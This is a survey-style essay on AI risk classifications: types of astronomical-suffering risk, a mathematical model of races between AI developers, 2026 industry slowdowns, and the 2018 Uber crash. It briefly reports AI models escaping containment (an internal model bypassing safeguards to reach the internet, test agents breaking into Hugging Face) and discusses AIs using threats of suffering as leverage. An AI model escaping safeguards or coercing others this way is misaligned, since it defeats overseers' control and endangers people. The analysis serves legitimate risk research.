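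Turchin and Denkenberger left the probabilities of their scenarios for future work. They argued that the list had to come first, because a Bayesian approach requires a full range of plausible hypotheses before anyone can evaluate them. The probabilities of competing hypotheses must add up to one, so omitting a hypothesis makes the others look more likely than they are. *Dark Speculation* (2025) similarly calls systematic speculation about catastrophic events an essential precondition for evaluating the risk.

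Estimates can't wait until the list of scenarios is complete, though it is reasonable to look for scenarios first. Turchin and Denkenberger thought it likely that their own list was missing some of the most serious risks, so waiting for a complete one could mean never making an estimate. An analyst can instead reserve some probability for "something else", as Bostrom did in his lists with words rather than numbers, or treat the total for the known scenarios as a lower bound. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) also advises companies not to rely on a single taxonomy, which would matter less if any taxonomy could be complete.

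Turchin and Denkenberger roughly judged how likely some scenarios were. They considered late-stage halting improbable, doubted that killer drones alone would cause a global catastrophe, and thought an AI was less likely to kill people for their atoms than earlier writers had supposed. If they had written "low" or "higher" beside each entry, readers could have compared the scenarios and disputed the rankings. They also deliberately left out some uses of narrow AI that might give terrorists ideas.

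## Types of risk of astronomical suffering (2017–2018)

Turchin and Denkenberger's catalogue excludes futures in which intelligent life survives but suffers on a vast scale. Researchers call the possibility of such a future an s-risk, short for "suffering risk". In 2017 and 2018 a few people, most of them at the Foundational Research Institute in Berlin (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), defined s-risks and began to sort them by how they might come about.

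### How s-risks differ from extinction

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) defined an s-risk as the risk of an outcome with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than in all of Earth's history. They argued that if a person can meet a fate worse than death, a civilisation may be able to meet one worse than extinction. In one survey of seriously ill hospital patients, a majority judged that being unable to get out of bed, or needing a feeding tube to live, would be worse than death.

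*S-risks* (Daniel, 2017), a conference talk, compared risks by scope, or how many individuals they affect, and by severity, or how bad the outcome is for each one. A fatal car crash is severe but affects few people. Human extinction affects every future generation and removes everything of value. A risk of astronomical suffering, or s-risk, could affect sentient life throughout the universe, and it adds something terrible as well as removing what is good. Daniel put the severity of s-risks at roughly that of factory farming, but factory farming itself is too small to count as one, even though people slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) set the threshold at suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's.

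Extinction risks and s-risks can need different remedies. Daniel imagined a superintelligence that always shuts down after 1,000 years. The shutdown would hardly reduce the risk of extinction, since the AI could kill everyone in its first year, but it would prevent long-lasting s-risks. Disaster shelters, by contrast, might help humanity survive but don't affect how good or bad the future is if it does.

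The definition counts suffering without subtracting happiness, so an outcome can be an s-risk even if most people in it live well. Sotala and Gloor distinguished three kinds of outcome:

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population at some time suffers so badly that the total dwarfs all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a net suffering outcome, more people at some time have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones.
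- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the same is true of all the people who will ever live.

Suffering can reach an astronomical scale even if only a tiny fraction of minds suffer. By one published estimate, a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a million of them lived in torment, there would be 10¹⁹ victims, roughly 100 million times the number of humans ever born.

A net suffering outcome need not be pan-generational. Suppose that 60 trillion people in one age are mostly unhappy and 40 trillion are mostly happy, while in all other ages together 10 trillion are unhappy and 900 trillion are happy. The bad age is a net suffering outcome, but over all time the happy outnumber the unhappy by 940 trillion to 70 trillion. A classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, might accept the bad age for the sake of the others. Someone who thinks no amount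 of happiness can make up for torture would refuse if any of the unhappy people were tortured.

Daniel's talk presented s-risks as the worst kind of existential risk, but a note added in 2019 qualified this. If a quarter of the universe is full of suffering and the rest is full of happiness, an s-risk has occurred. But people who think the happiness outweighs the suffering may see this outcome as fulfilling humanity's potential, which is the opposite of an existential catastrophe.

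### Incidental, agential and natural suffering

Baumann sorted s-risks by the mechanism that produces the suffering. Incidental suffering is a by-product of pursuing another goal. The agents responsible either don't care about it or would prefer to avoid it but won't make the sacrifices needed. Baumann gave three reasons agents might cause such suffering. It might make production cheaper, as it does on factory farms. It might provide information, as when an AI simulates conscious people to predict how real ones will behave. It might also entertain, if the characters in violent games became sentient.

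Sotala and Gloor explained why a superintelligence might find suffering useful. Pain evolved as a way of guiding behaviour, which suggests it may be the simplest way. A superintelligence that needed worker programs might therefore build ones that feel pain. If it wanted them to be obedient, it might leave out happiness, because according to one psychological theory the two have different functions. Fear and disgust prompt specific responses, such as fleeing, while joy leads to play, which builds up an individual's skills and resources.

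They also discussed what Bostrom called "mind crime", in which an AI creates sentient minds inside its simulations and then mistreats or deletes them. Yudkowsky's 2003 joke table had included much the same idea in its entry about imagined beings who turn out to be real.

Agential suffering is suffering that somebody intends. Baumann listed sadism, hatred of another group and the wish for revenge or excessive punishment as causes, and thought malevolent leaders could make all of them worse. Sotala and Gloor gave an example in which the AI has no bad intentions. Its creators tell it to give every living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there, and some of the owners use theirs for cruelty.

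Natural suffering occurs without any powerful agent causing it. Wild animals go hungry, get sick and are hunted by other animals, and the same could be true on many other planets. If people took wildlife to those planets, Baumann would classify the suffering as incidental. He was less worried about natural suffering because nobody has found life elsewhere and he saw little reason to expect a new source of it on an astronomical scale.

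Baumann added three other ways to divide s-risks. One is by victim: humans, other animals or artificial minds. Another separates risks that people can influence, at least in principle, from suffering in parts of the universe too distant to reach, which he thought deserved no effort. The last separates known from unknown risks. A medieval scholar could not have foreseen the atomic bomb, and Baumann thought all his examples together might account for only a small fraction of s-risks. Bostrom's entry for "Something unforeseen" has no subdivisions, but Baumann divided unknown risks into possible unforeseen by-products, unforeseen reasons to hurt others on purpose, and natural suffering that nobody has noticed, which gives at least some idea of where to look.

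### Where the types match accident, misuse and structure

The two schemes agree about a sadist, whose use of AI is both agential and misuse. They often disagree about other cases.

| Case | Type of s-risk | Place in the 2019 split |
|---|---|---|
| A sadist torments simulated people | Agential | Misuse |
| Competing companies use software that suffers because it works better | Incidental | Structure, and perhaps misuse |
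| A superintelligence with the wrong goal simulates suffering people for research | Incidental | Accident |
| A training error makes an AI seek suffering | Agential | Accident |
| One of many rival AIs threatens to create suffering minds | Agential | Mostly structure |
| Wild animals suffer on planets nobody has visited | Natural | None |

The companies' software does exactly what its owners want. If one company gave up the practice, its competitors would continue, so the danger meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk. Sotala and Gloor took a similar scenario from Bostrom, who pointed out that anxious or unhappy minds might be the most productive workers. Competition would then favour making them. Hanson expected digital workers to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor replied that this depends on profit and well-being happening to coincide.

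The same companies might also be guilty of misuse, which includes any unethical use of AI. That depends on whether the suffering of software matters morally and whether the companies know about it. Daniel worried that the first sentient AIs might be "voiceless", unable to tell anyone that they were in pain. Their makers would then cause suffering without malice or malfunction, which neither misuse nor accident describes well.

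The example of a training error comes from DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, which calls it a "near miss". Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI whose training fails completely will probably be indifferent to it. But an AI that has almost learned human values pays close attention to suffering, so a small mistake could make it increase suffering instead of reducing it. OpenAI once had a harmless version of this problem when a bug made a language model produce as much text as possible of the kind people had rated badly. A near miss belongs to the agential type because the AI intends the suffering, although its makers intended the opposite.

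Threats can lead to intended suffering even when nobody values it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one AI threatens to create suffering minds unless another hands over resources worth 10, and that carrying out the threat would cost the first AI 1. If q is the chance that the other AI gives in, the threat is worth making when

10q − (1 − q) > 0, or q > 1/11.

Daniel treated conflict as a separate route from evil intent and accident, because agents competing for resources can threaten to create suffering, and carry out the threat, even if all of them dislike suffering. An AI that expected such a threat to succeed only 10% of the time would still make it. If it always followed through, it would create the suffering in the other 90% of cases. The case is structural if another AI would make the same threat in the first one's place. In a world with only two AIs, replacing the one that makes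 threats might be enough to prevent them.

A threat to create suffering works only against an AI that cares about suffering. Sotala and Gloor therefore saw a problem with one of their own proposals, which was to give an AI a simple fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails a safety check. If the fallback goal were to reduce suffering, rival AIs would have a reason to create suffering to blackmail the AI.

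Natural suffering does not fit the 2019 split because it need not involve AI. Baumann acknowledged that "risk" may be the wrong word for suffering that is already happening, and used it to mean the risk that people will not do what they could to reduce that suffering. The closest match in the older schemes is Turchin and Denkenberger's column for an AI that doesn't exist or doesn't act. On some moral views, failing to help is less serious than causing harm. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers whether an omission imposes a risk on anyone. A safety inspector who skips a check on an aeroplane clearly imposes a risk, but it is less clear that a civilisation does so by leaving the animals on a distant planet alone.

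### Objections and replies

Daniel admitted that he first found these ideas absurd, since people can't yet travel even to Mars. But he argued that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, so they underestimate events without precedent. Baumann warned that the same bias can make a vivid scenario seem more representative than it is, so he described many scenarios briefly instead of one in detail. Because the bias can make s-risks seem either too unlikely or too likely, pointing it out doesn't settle how probable they are.

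Daniel also rejected the comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that hell is so bad that people should try to avoid it however unlikely it is. He accepted that s-risks may be unlikely but thought they were far more than a conceptual possibility, because people already had other reasons to expect the technologies most likely to cause them, superintelligence and artificial sentience. He concluded that s-risks were not much less likely than extinction caused by AI.

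Extinction and s-risks can arise from the same technologies without being equally likely. A misaligned superintelligence might cause extinction just by using resources that people need. For it to cause an s-risk, three more conditions would usually have to hold: digital minds can suffer, the AI's goals favour creating enormous numbers of them, and it has no better design that avoids suffering. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding given the ones before it, only one such AI in eight would cause an s-risk. S-risks can also arise without a misaligned AI, which raises their total probability, but DiGiovanni concedes that the worst ones seem much less likely than extinction. 80,000 Hours' *'S-risks'* profile makes the same judgement about outcomes worse than extinction. It adds that the answer depends on how s-risks are defined, since a much larger population could suffer far more in total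 than Earth's past inhabitants, even if most of its members were happy.

Some critics doubt that anyone would want so much suffering. Sotala and Gloor discussed Ben West's argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". Factory farming exists because it is cheap, so cheaper meat grown from cells could end it. West acknowledged that pursuing efficiency could still cause vast suffering, for example in simulated game worlds full of sentient characters. Shulman had argued that even slightly benevolent civilisations would create more intense pleasure than intense pain. If he is right, a net suffering outcome is unlikely, but an astronomical suffering outcome could still occur, because happiness elsewhere doesn't reduce the number of victims.

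Another objection is that s-risks deserve priority only on moral views that give suffering special weight. Classical utilitarians may prefer to work on ensuring that a vast, happy population comes to exist. DiGiovanni replies that people who are unsure which moral view is right should favour actions that most views support, and that severe suffering is bad on nearly all views. But the same uncertainty can support preventing extinction first, so that people survive to work out what matters. DiGiovanni answers that in many s-risk futures humans have already lost control to AI, or have settled so far apart that they can't coordinate. This shows that survival isn't enough to keep humanity's options open, but not that s-risks should come first, because extinction closes those options too.

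Knutsson thinks it is especially wrong to expose people to a risk of extreme suffering when they haven't consented and others benefit. This argument doesn't depend on adding up happiness and suffering. Space settlement could impose such a risk, because the victims in a bad future would probably be different people from those who would have lived happily in a good one. He concludes that measures against extinction should generally not increase the risk of severe, large-scale suffering. That would still allow many measures, such as preventing major wars.

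Doubts about digital sentience affect more of the list. Daniel pointed out that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow artificial sentience in principle, but that doesn't mean it will ever exist. Sotala and Gloor called the requirements for consciousness and suffering a major question mark. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent superintelligence might create huge numbers of suffering programs without intending to, but such programs may be rare if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model. The philosopher David Pearce has also proposed minds that respond to differences in pleasure and never need pain. If digital minds can't suffer, most scenarios in which AI causes an s-risk disappear, but spreading wildlife to other planets would still be dangerous.

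### Revisions up to 2026

In *Risk factors for s-risks*, Baumann (2019) shifted attention from types of scenario to conditions that make s-risks more likely or more severe. The Center on Long-Term Risk's introduction to the post called work on individual scenarios highly speculative. Its example of a risk factor was poor governance, which might not cause a particular disaster but can hinder the response to it. Like Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, also published in February 2019, the post moved away from the last step in the causal chain. Baumann returned to the typology in 2022, when he revised it and published the book *Avoiding the Worst*.

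Others kept Baumann's three types but changed what they covered. DiGiovanni added near misses and conflicts between AIs to the agential type. 80,000 Hours also classes harm from indifference to other groups as agential, although Baumann had made indifference one of the marks of incidental suffering. A factory farm run by people who don't care about animals could therefore be classed as either agential or incidental.

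The recommended remedies changed as well. In 2017, Sotala and Gloor expected that research on aligning AI with human values would also reduce s-risks, since most people don't want vast suffering. DiGiovanni doubts that this research reliably helps. People with ordinary values might spread life through space without preventing the suffering in it, a malevolent ruler could use an obedient AI, and better but still imperfect alignment could make near misses more likely. He considers research on cooperation between AI systems a safer choice.

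The Center on Long-Term Risk has moved in that direction. According to its *Research* page, it aims to address worst-case risks from advanced AI, and its work in 2026 includes "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off. For example, two AIs could agree in advance to carry out only harmless substitutes for their threats, so that a failed negotiation need not cause any suffering.

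## Models of a race between AI developers (2009–2018)

AI developers can also end up in a conflict that none of them wants. The older classifications hardly covered this, and even Turchin and Denkenberger's column for interacting agents had no entry for a race between AI projects. But from 2009 a few researchers studied such races separately, and in 2013 three of them published a mathematical model of one.

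### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The work began with a dispute over whether governments should slow AI research to allow time to make it safe. Several authors supported this, but others replied that competition between countries would defeat any such attempt, as it had defeated efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) examined how far that comparison holds.

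Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the argument that an AI race might be winner-take-all. The United States tested a nuclear bomb four years before the Soviet Union and seven years before Britain, but this lead wasn't enough to keep its monopoly. If AI systems greatly accelerated research, however, a lead of a few months might put a country many generations of technology ahead, enough to disarm its nuclear-armed rivals safely.

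AI could also cause a catastrophe during its development. Physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated that a nuclear test was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, so the project provides little evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a real chance of disaster. An AI accident would threaten everybody, while the winner of the race would get most of the benefits. Shulman and Armstrong expected the countries that were most optimistic or careless about the risk to take the lead.

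They concluded that countries had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to enforce. Inspectors can look for uranium and large industrial plants, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers. A country that cheated successfully might also become too powerful to punish.

### How the race model works

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

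A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The number µ sets how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 0.1, a reckless team will beat almost any careful one, but if µ is 10, recklessness rarely changes who wins.

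The model's Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level, depends on what the teams know.

**No information.** Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/µ. But its AI is also more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

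se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

Safety can't exceed 1, so all the teams take full precautions if µ is at least en.

**Private information.** Now suppose each team knows only its own capability, x. It wins if all its rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Balancing the gain against the cost again gives e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is

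s = x/k, where k = 1 + e(n − 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams are more careful because they will probably win anyway.

**Public information.** If everyone knows every team's capability, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ. It prefers to lose if s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, the value it puts on the leader's success. The leader can therefore choose any safety level up to

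s = Δ/e,

and it takes full precautions if the gap is at least e.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the chance of disaster.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

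### A race between two teams

For example, suppose two teams have µ = 1.5 and maximum enmity, e = 1. Team A has a capability of 0.9 and team B has 0.6.

With no information, both choose a safety level of 1.5/2 = 0.75. A wins, and the chance of disaster is 25%. With private information, A chooses 0.45 and B chooses 0.3. A still wins, but the chance of disaster is 55%. With public information, A knows that B is only 0.3 behind, so it lowers its safety level to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. B could then catch up only by taking no precautions, which would make a disaster certain if B won.

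The better team wins every time. The race doesn't change who builds the AI, only how dangerous it is.

Information can also make the race safer. If A had 1.4 and B had 0.2, A would choose 0.7 with private information, leaving a 30% chance of disaster. With public information, A would take full precautions because it would see that B was too far behind to catch up. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 25% with no information, 50% with private information and about 52% with public information.

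### When more teams, enmity or information add to the danger

The formulas give these chances of disaster for other races:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but the last two rows contain an exception. When information is private, only weak teams take risks, and if capability matters a lot, a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. When information is public, extra teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are more likely to be close in capability.

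Teams that know nothing are the safest in every row, since they can't tell when cutting corners would decide the race. Public information is riskier than private information in the first row, but slightly safer when there is less enmity and µ is the same.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams, sharing discoveries and building trust to reduce enmity. They also suggested that teams keep their capabilities secret when openness is dangerous, but acknowledged that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

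The model takes enmity as given, but the way people talk about rivals can increase it. *Avoiding the Precipice*, a 2017 workshop report by Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, warned that even an apparent winner-takes-all race could tempt developers to neglect safety and break agreements. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of describing AI development as a race from the dangers of an actual race. They were concerned about corner-cutting and conflict, and looked for descriptions that would encourage collaboration instead.

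The narrative has spread since then. Large technology companies promote the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh. A company that says its rival's victory would be a catastrophe is in effect claiming that e is close to 1. If politicians and engineers believe it, they have more reason to accept risks.

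### Changing the assumptions

The assumption of a single prize matters most if AI develops gradually. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered multipolar scenarios, in which several powerful AI systems or developers exist and none is dominant. If people could copy digital workers cheaply, wages might fall below what a human needs to live, leaving people dependent on investments or charity. The digital workers might multiply until they too earned only enough to keep running. Bostrom also doubted that a multipolar world would last, since one power might later become dominant or the powers might unite by treaty. All of these outcomes could occur without the winner's AI malfunctioning, so they would count as successes in the race model.

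The losers of a race may also refuse to accept defeat. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the usual reasons for the United States to race towards superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a race makes war between great powers more likely. The 2013 model leaves out war and every other interaction between teams except competition.

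Another assumption is that each equal increase in safety slows a team by the same amount. Some precautions may not slow a team at all, or may even help it, as when customers prefer a model that reliably follows instructions. Suppose teams can raise safety to 0.4 without slowing down. With no information, the two teams in the example would still choose 0.75, because precautions beyond 0.4 would slow them as much as before. Five teams would otherwise choose 0.3, so raising safety to 0.4 would lower their chance of disaster from 70% to 60%.

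A regulator could have a larger effect. If the law required a safety level of at least 0.9, both teams in the two-team example would choose exactly 0.9, and the chance of disaster would fall from 25% to 10%. But the regulator would have to measure safety and catch violators, the difficulty Shulman and Armstrong described in 2011.

Communication helps only if the teams can make believable promises. In the two-team race with no information, each team's expected value is 0.375 in equilibrium and would be 0.5 if both took full precautions. If team A takes full precautions and team B cheats, B does best with a safety level of about 0.9, which raises its expected value only from 0.5 to 0.51. A's falls to 0.44, still above its equilibrium value. A would therefore benefit from binding itself to full safety even if B did not, and the chance of disaster would fall from 25% to about 5%.

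A binding commitment to full safety by one team helps much less when there are more competitors. If one of five teams made that commitment, the other four would keep racing, and the chance of disaster would fall only from 70% to about 62%. This five-team race meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk, because making one team more careful hardly changes the danger.

### Later models with luck and laggards

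In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to a race between two states:

P(win) = 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two states' scores, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 65% of the time if m is 6 and 99% of the time if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the rule approaches the one from 2013, in which the higher score always wins.

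Luck can change whether it is safer to make capabilities public or keep them private. When small leads decide the race, publicity can be more dangerous, because states that learn they are close cut corners to win. When luck matters more, a small gain in speed is worth less, and publicity becomes safer. In the main illustration, the switch comes at m = 6. Having no information remains at least as safe as having private information.

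Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated the danger of secrecy with the nuclear missile race of the 1950s. The United States thought the Soviet Union was far ahead and built missiles rapidly. By the time it learned otherwise in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviets had four. The case fits their model but doesn't test it, because they chose their examples as illustrations.

They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser tests dangerous technology too, each state bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but controls only part of the total risk. With no information and maximum enmity, safety can fall by half when both states' precautions count equally.

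Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models races in which a lagging state may catch up. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. If they are highly hostile and the laggard is not far behind, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. In that case, catching up makes the race safer. The 2013 model does not capture this effect because, with public information, its second team never wins and a closer race is always more dangerous. Even if Turchin and Denkenberger were right about a seven-day gap, the gap alone would not show how dangerous the race was.

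The same three authors found that making a technology safer can fail to reduce the total risk or even increase it, because states respond by using more dangerous versions. The race model from 2013 can produce a similar effect. Suppose engineers reduce the chance that a winner with no precautions causes a disaster from 100% to 80%. In the two-team race with no information, both teams respond by lowering their safety level from 0.75 to 0.5, and the overall chance of disaster rises from 25% to 40%. Once both teams have dropped all precautions, further improvements reduce the risk because the teams have nothing left to cut. But the risk falls below the original 25% only when a winner with no precautions would cause a disaster less than 25% of the time.

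### The slowdowns of 2026

A reader of Shulman and Armstrong's 2011 text asked in a comment whether a race between companies also deserved attention. By 2026, companies were leading the race, and some of them slowed down. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. The four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

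Later that month, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable.

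These events are evidence that a company can slow down despite competition. This is consistent with the model, which allows even full precautions in some races. OpenAI's September pause is easy to explain without cooperation. If a company learns that carelessness is more dangerous than it thought, extra precautions become worth more to it, so its best choice is to slow down even if its rivals don't. In the calculation about recklessness, teams likewise raise their safety level from 0.5 to 0.75 when they learn that the danger is 100% instead of 80%.

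Anthropic's delay in November is harder to interpret, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company may have believed it could delay and still stay ahead. It may have cared more about avoiding a disaster than about who won, or hoped its rivals would delay too. Outsiders can't measure enmity or a company's estimate of its lead, so they can't tell whether Anthropic was more careful than the equilibrium predicts.

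The companies also had motives that the model leaves out. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制* cites the journalist Reed Albergotti, who thinks a slowdown benefits the laboratories because each new model costs far more than the last. Anthropic listed its shares 11 days before the essay. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down.

The companies also did not stop completely. Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

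The companies' proposals suggest that they didn't expect voluntary restraint to last. Amodei said that only a law could ensure widespread compliance, and he wanted independent assessors to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. In the model, such assessors could make a company's promises credible to its rivals. OpenAI wanted common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones. Armstrong and colleagues had modelled almost exactly this problem.

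The companies of 2026 could talk to each other, but they also risked prosecution if they agreed to slow their work, because competitors who do this may count as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. The 2013 model doesn't include this legal risk because it gives the teams no way to make a deal.

How rivals behave during a pause would be better evidence about the equilibrium than what they say. In the two-team example, B responds to A's commitment by raising its safety from 0.75 to about 0.9, but in a race with five teams the others hardly respond. Anthropic planned to resume in January 2027, or later if its security work had not progressed enough. If its competitors used those weeks to train faster, that would suggest the developers were still in a race where one company's caution makes little difference.

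## Four cases sorted by every scheme

Competition between developers may have contributed to a death in March 2018, when a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The crash is useful for comparing the classifications because Turchin and Denkenberger explained it one way and Zwetsloot and Dafoe another. The other three cases have different causes. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, became abusive on Twitter in 2016. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear scenario, AI makes a country's nuclear forces seem vulnerable even though nothing fails and nobody misuses the AI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

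Most of the older schemes cover only catastrophes, so strictly they would leave out every case except perhaps the nuclear one. The table below ignores that limit and lists the category that best fits each case's cause. "None" means no category fits.

| Scheme | Uber crash | Tay | Nuclear forces | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and timing (2015) | Mistake, before deployment | On purpose, after deployment | None | Mistake, before deployment |
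| Malevolent builders (2016) | None | None | None | None |
| Timeline of failures (2016) | Repeat of a listed failure | Listed | None | New kind of failure |
| Fault tree (2016) | None | Adversary interferes with training | None | Containment and goal safety fail |
| Separate routes (2016–2018) | None | None | None | Escape, several AIs |
| Power and agency (2018) | Narrow AI, human error | Narrow AI, human terror | Narrow AI, interacting agents | Unaligned AI, power unclear |
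| Types of s-risk (2017–2018) | Incidental | Agential | Agential | Incidental |
| Race model (2013) | Fewer precautions | None | None | None |
| 2019 split | Accident and structure | Misuse and accident | Structure | Accident |

### What happened in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph with one operator behind the wheel, whose job was to take over in an emergency. The US accident investigators, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

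| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The label is "other" again, and the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the car plans to slow down gradually |
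| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

### Was pedestrian recognition the main problem?

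Turchin and Denkenberger, writing within months of the crash, looked for its one main contributor. They thought the AI clearly needed to get better at recognising pedestrians.

The final report partly supports them. Uber later simulated the crash with revised software, which recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. But Uber had also changed how the software predicted an object's path, which mattered as much as recognition. The new software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.

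The NTSB, however, expected a system under development to make mistakes, so it didn't think prevention should concentrate on the software. It criticised Uber for not preparing for those mistakes. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Turchin and Denkenberger had used her as an example of human error earlier in their article, but they still chose to concentrate prevention on the software.

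A small fault tree shows the problem with choosing one main contributor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test car has five safeguards: its driving software, its own emergency braking, the manufacturer's emergency braking, an operator and a second operator. If each independently fails in one out of ten dangerous encounters, all five fail together once in 100,000 encounters. If a company removes both kinds of emergency braking and the second operator, the car crashes once in 100 encounters. Software that fails one-tenth as often would reduce this to once in 1,000, and so would restoring any one of the removed safeguards.

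In practice the safeguards aren't independent. The NTSB cites research showing that people watch a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. Better pedestrian recognition might therefore make operators less attentive, which would offset some of its benefit.

### Did competition switch off the brakes?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to have prevented the crash. They said engineers had turned off the emergency brake because an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars.

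This account treats two braking systems as one. One was part of Uber's software, which engineers had restricted. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for a second so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. It would then brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but only if this would avoid a collision. The car was capable of about 9.

The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid Herzberg within those limits. Uber had also restricted how quickly the braking could build up. Even if the software had started braking at once, it would have slowed the car by only about 10 mph. The NTSB's earlier *Preliminary Report* had likewise described emergency braking as necessary to mitigate a collision, a weaker claim than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's.

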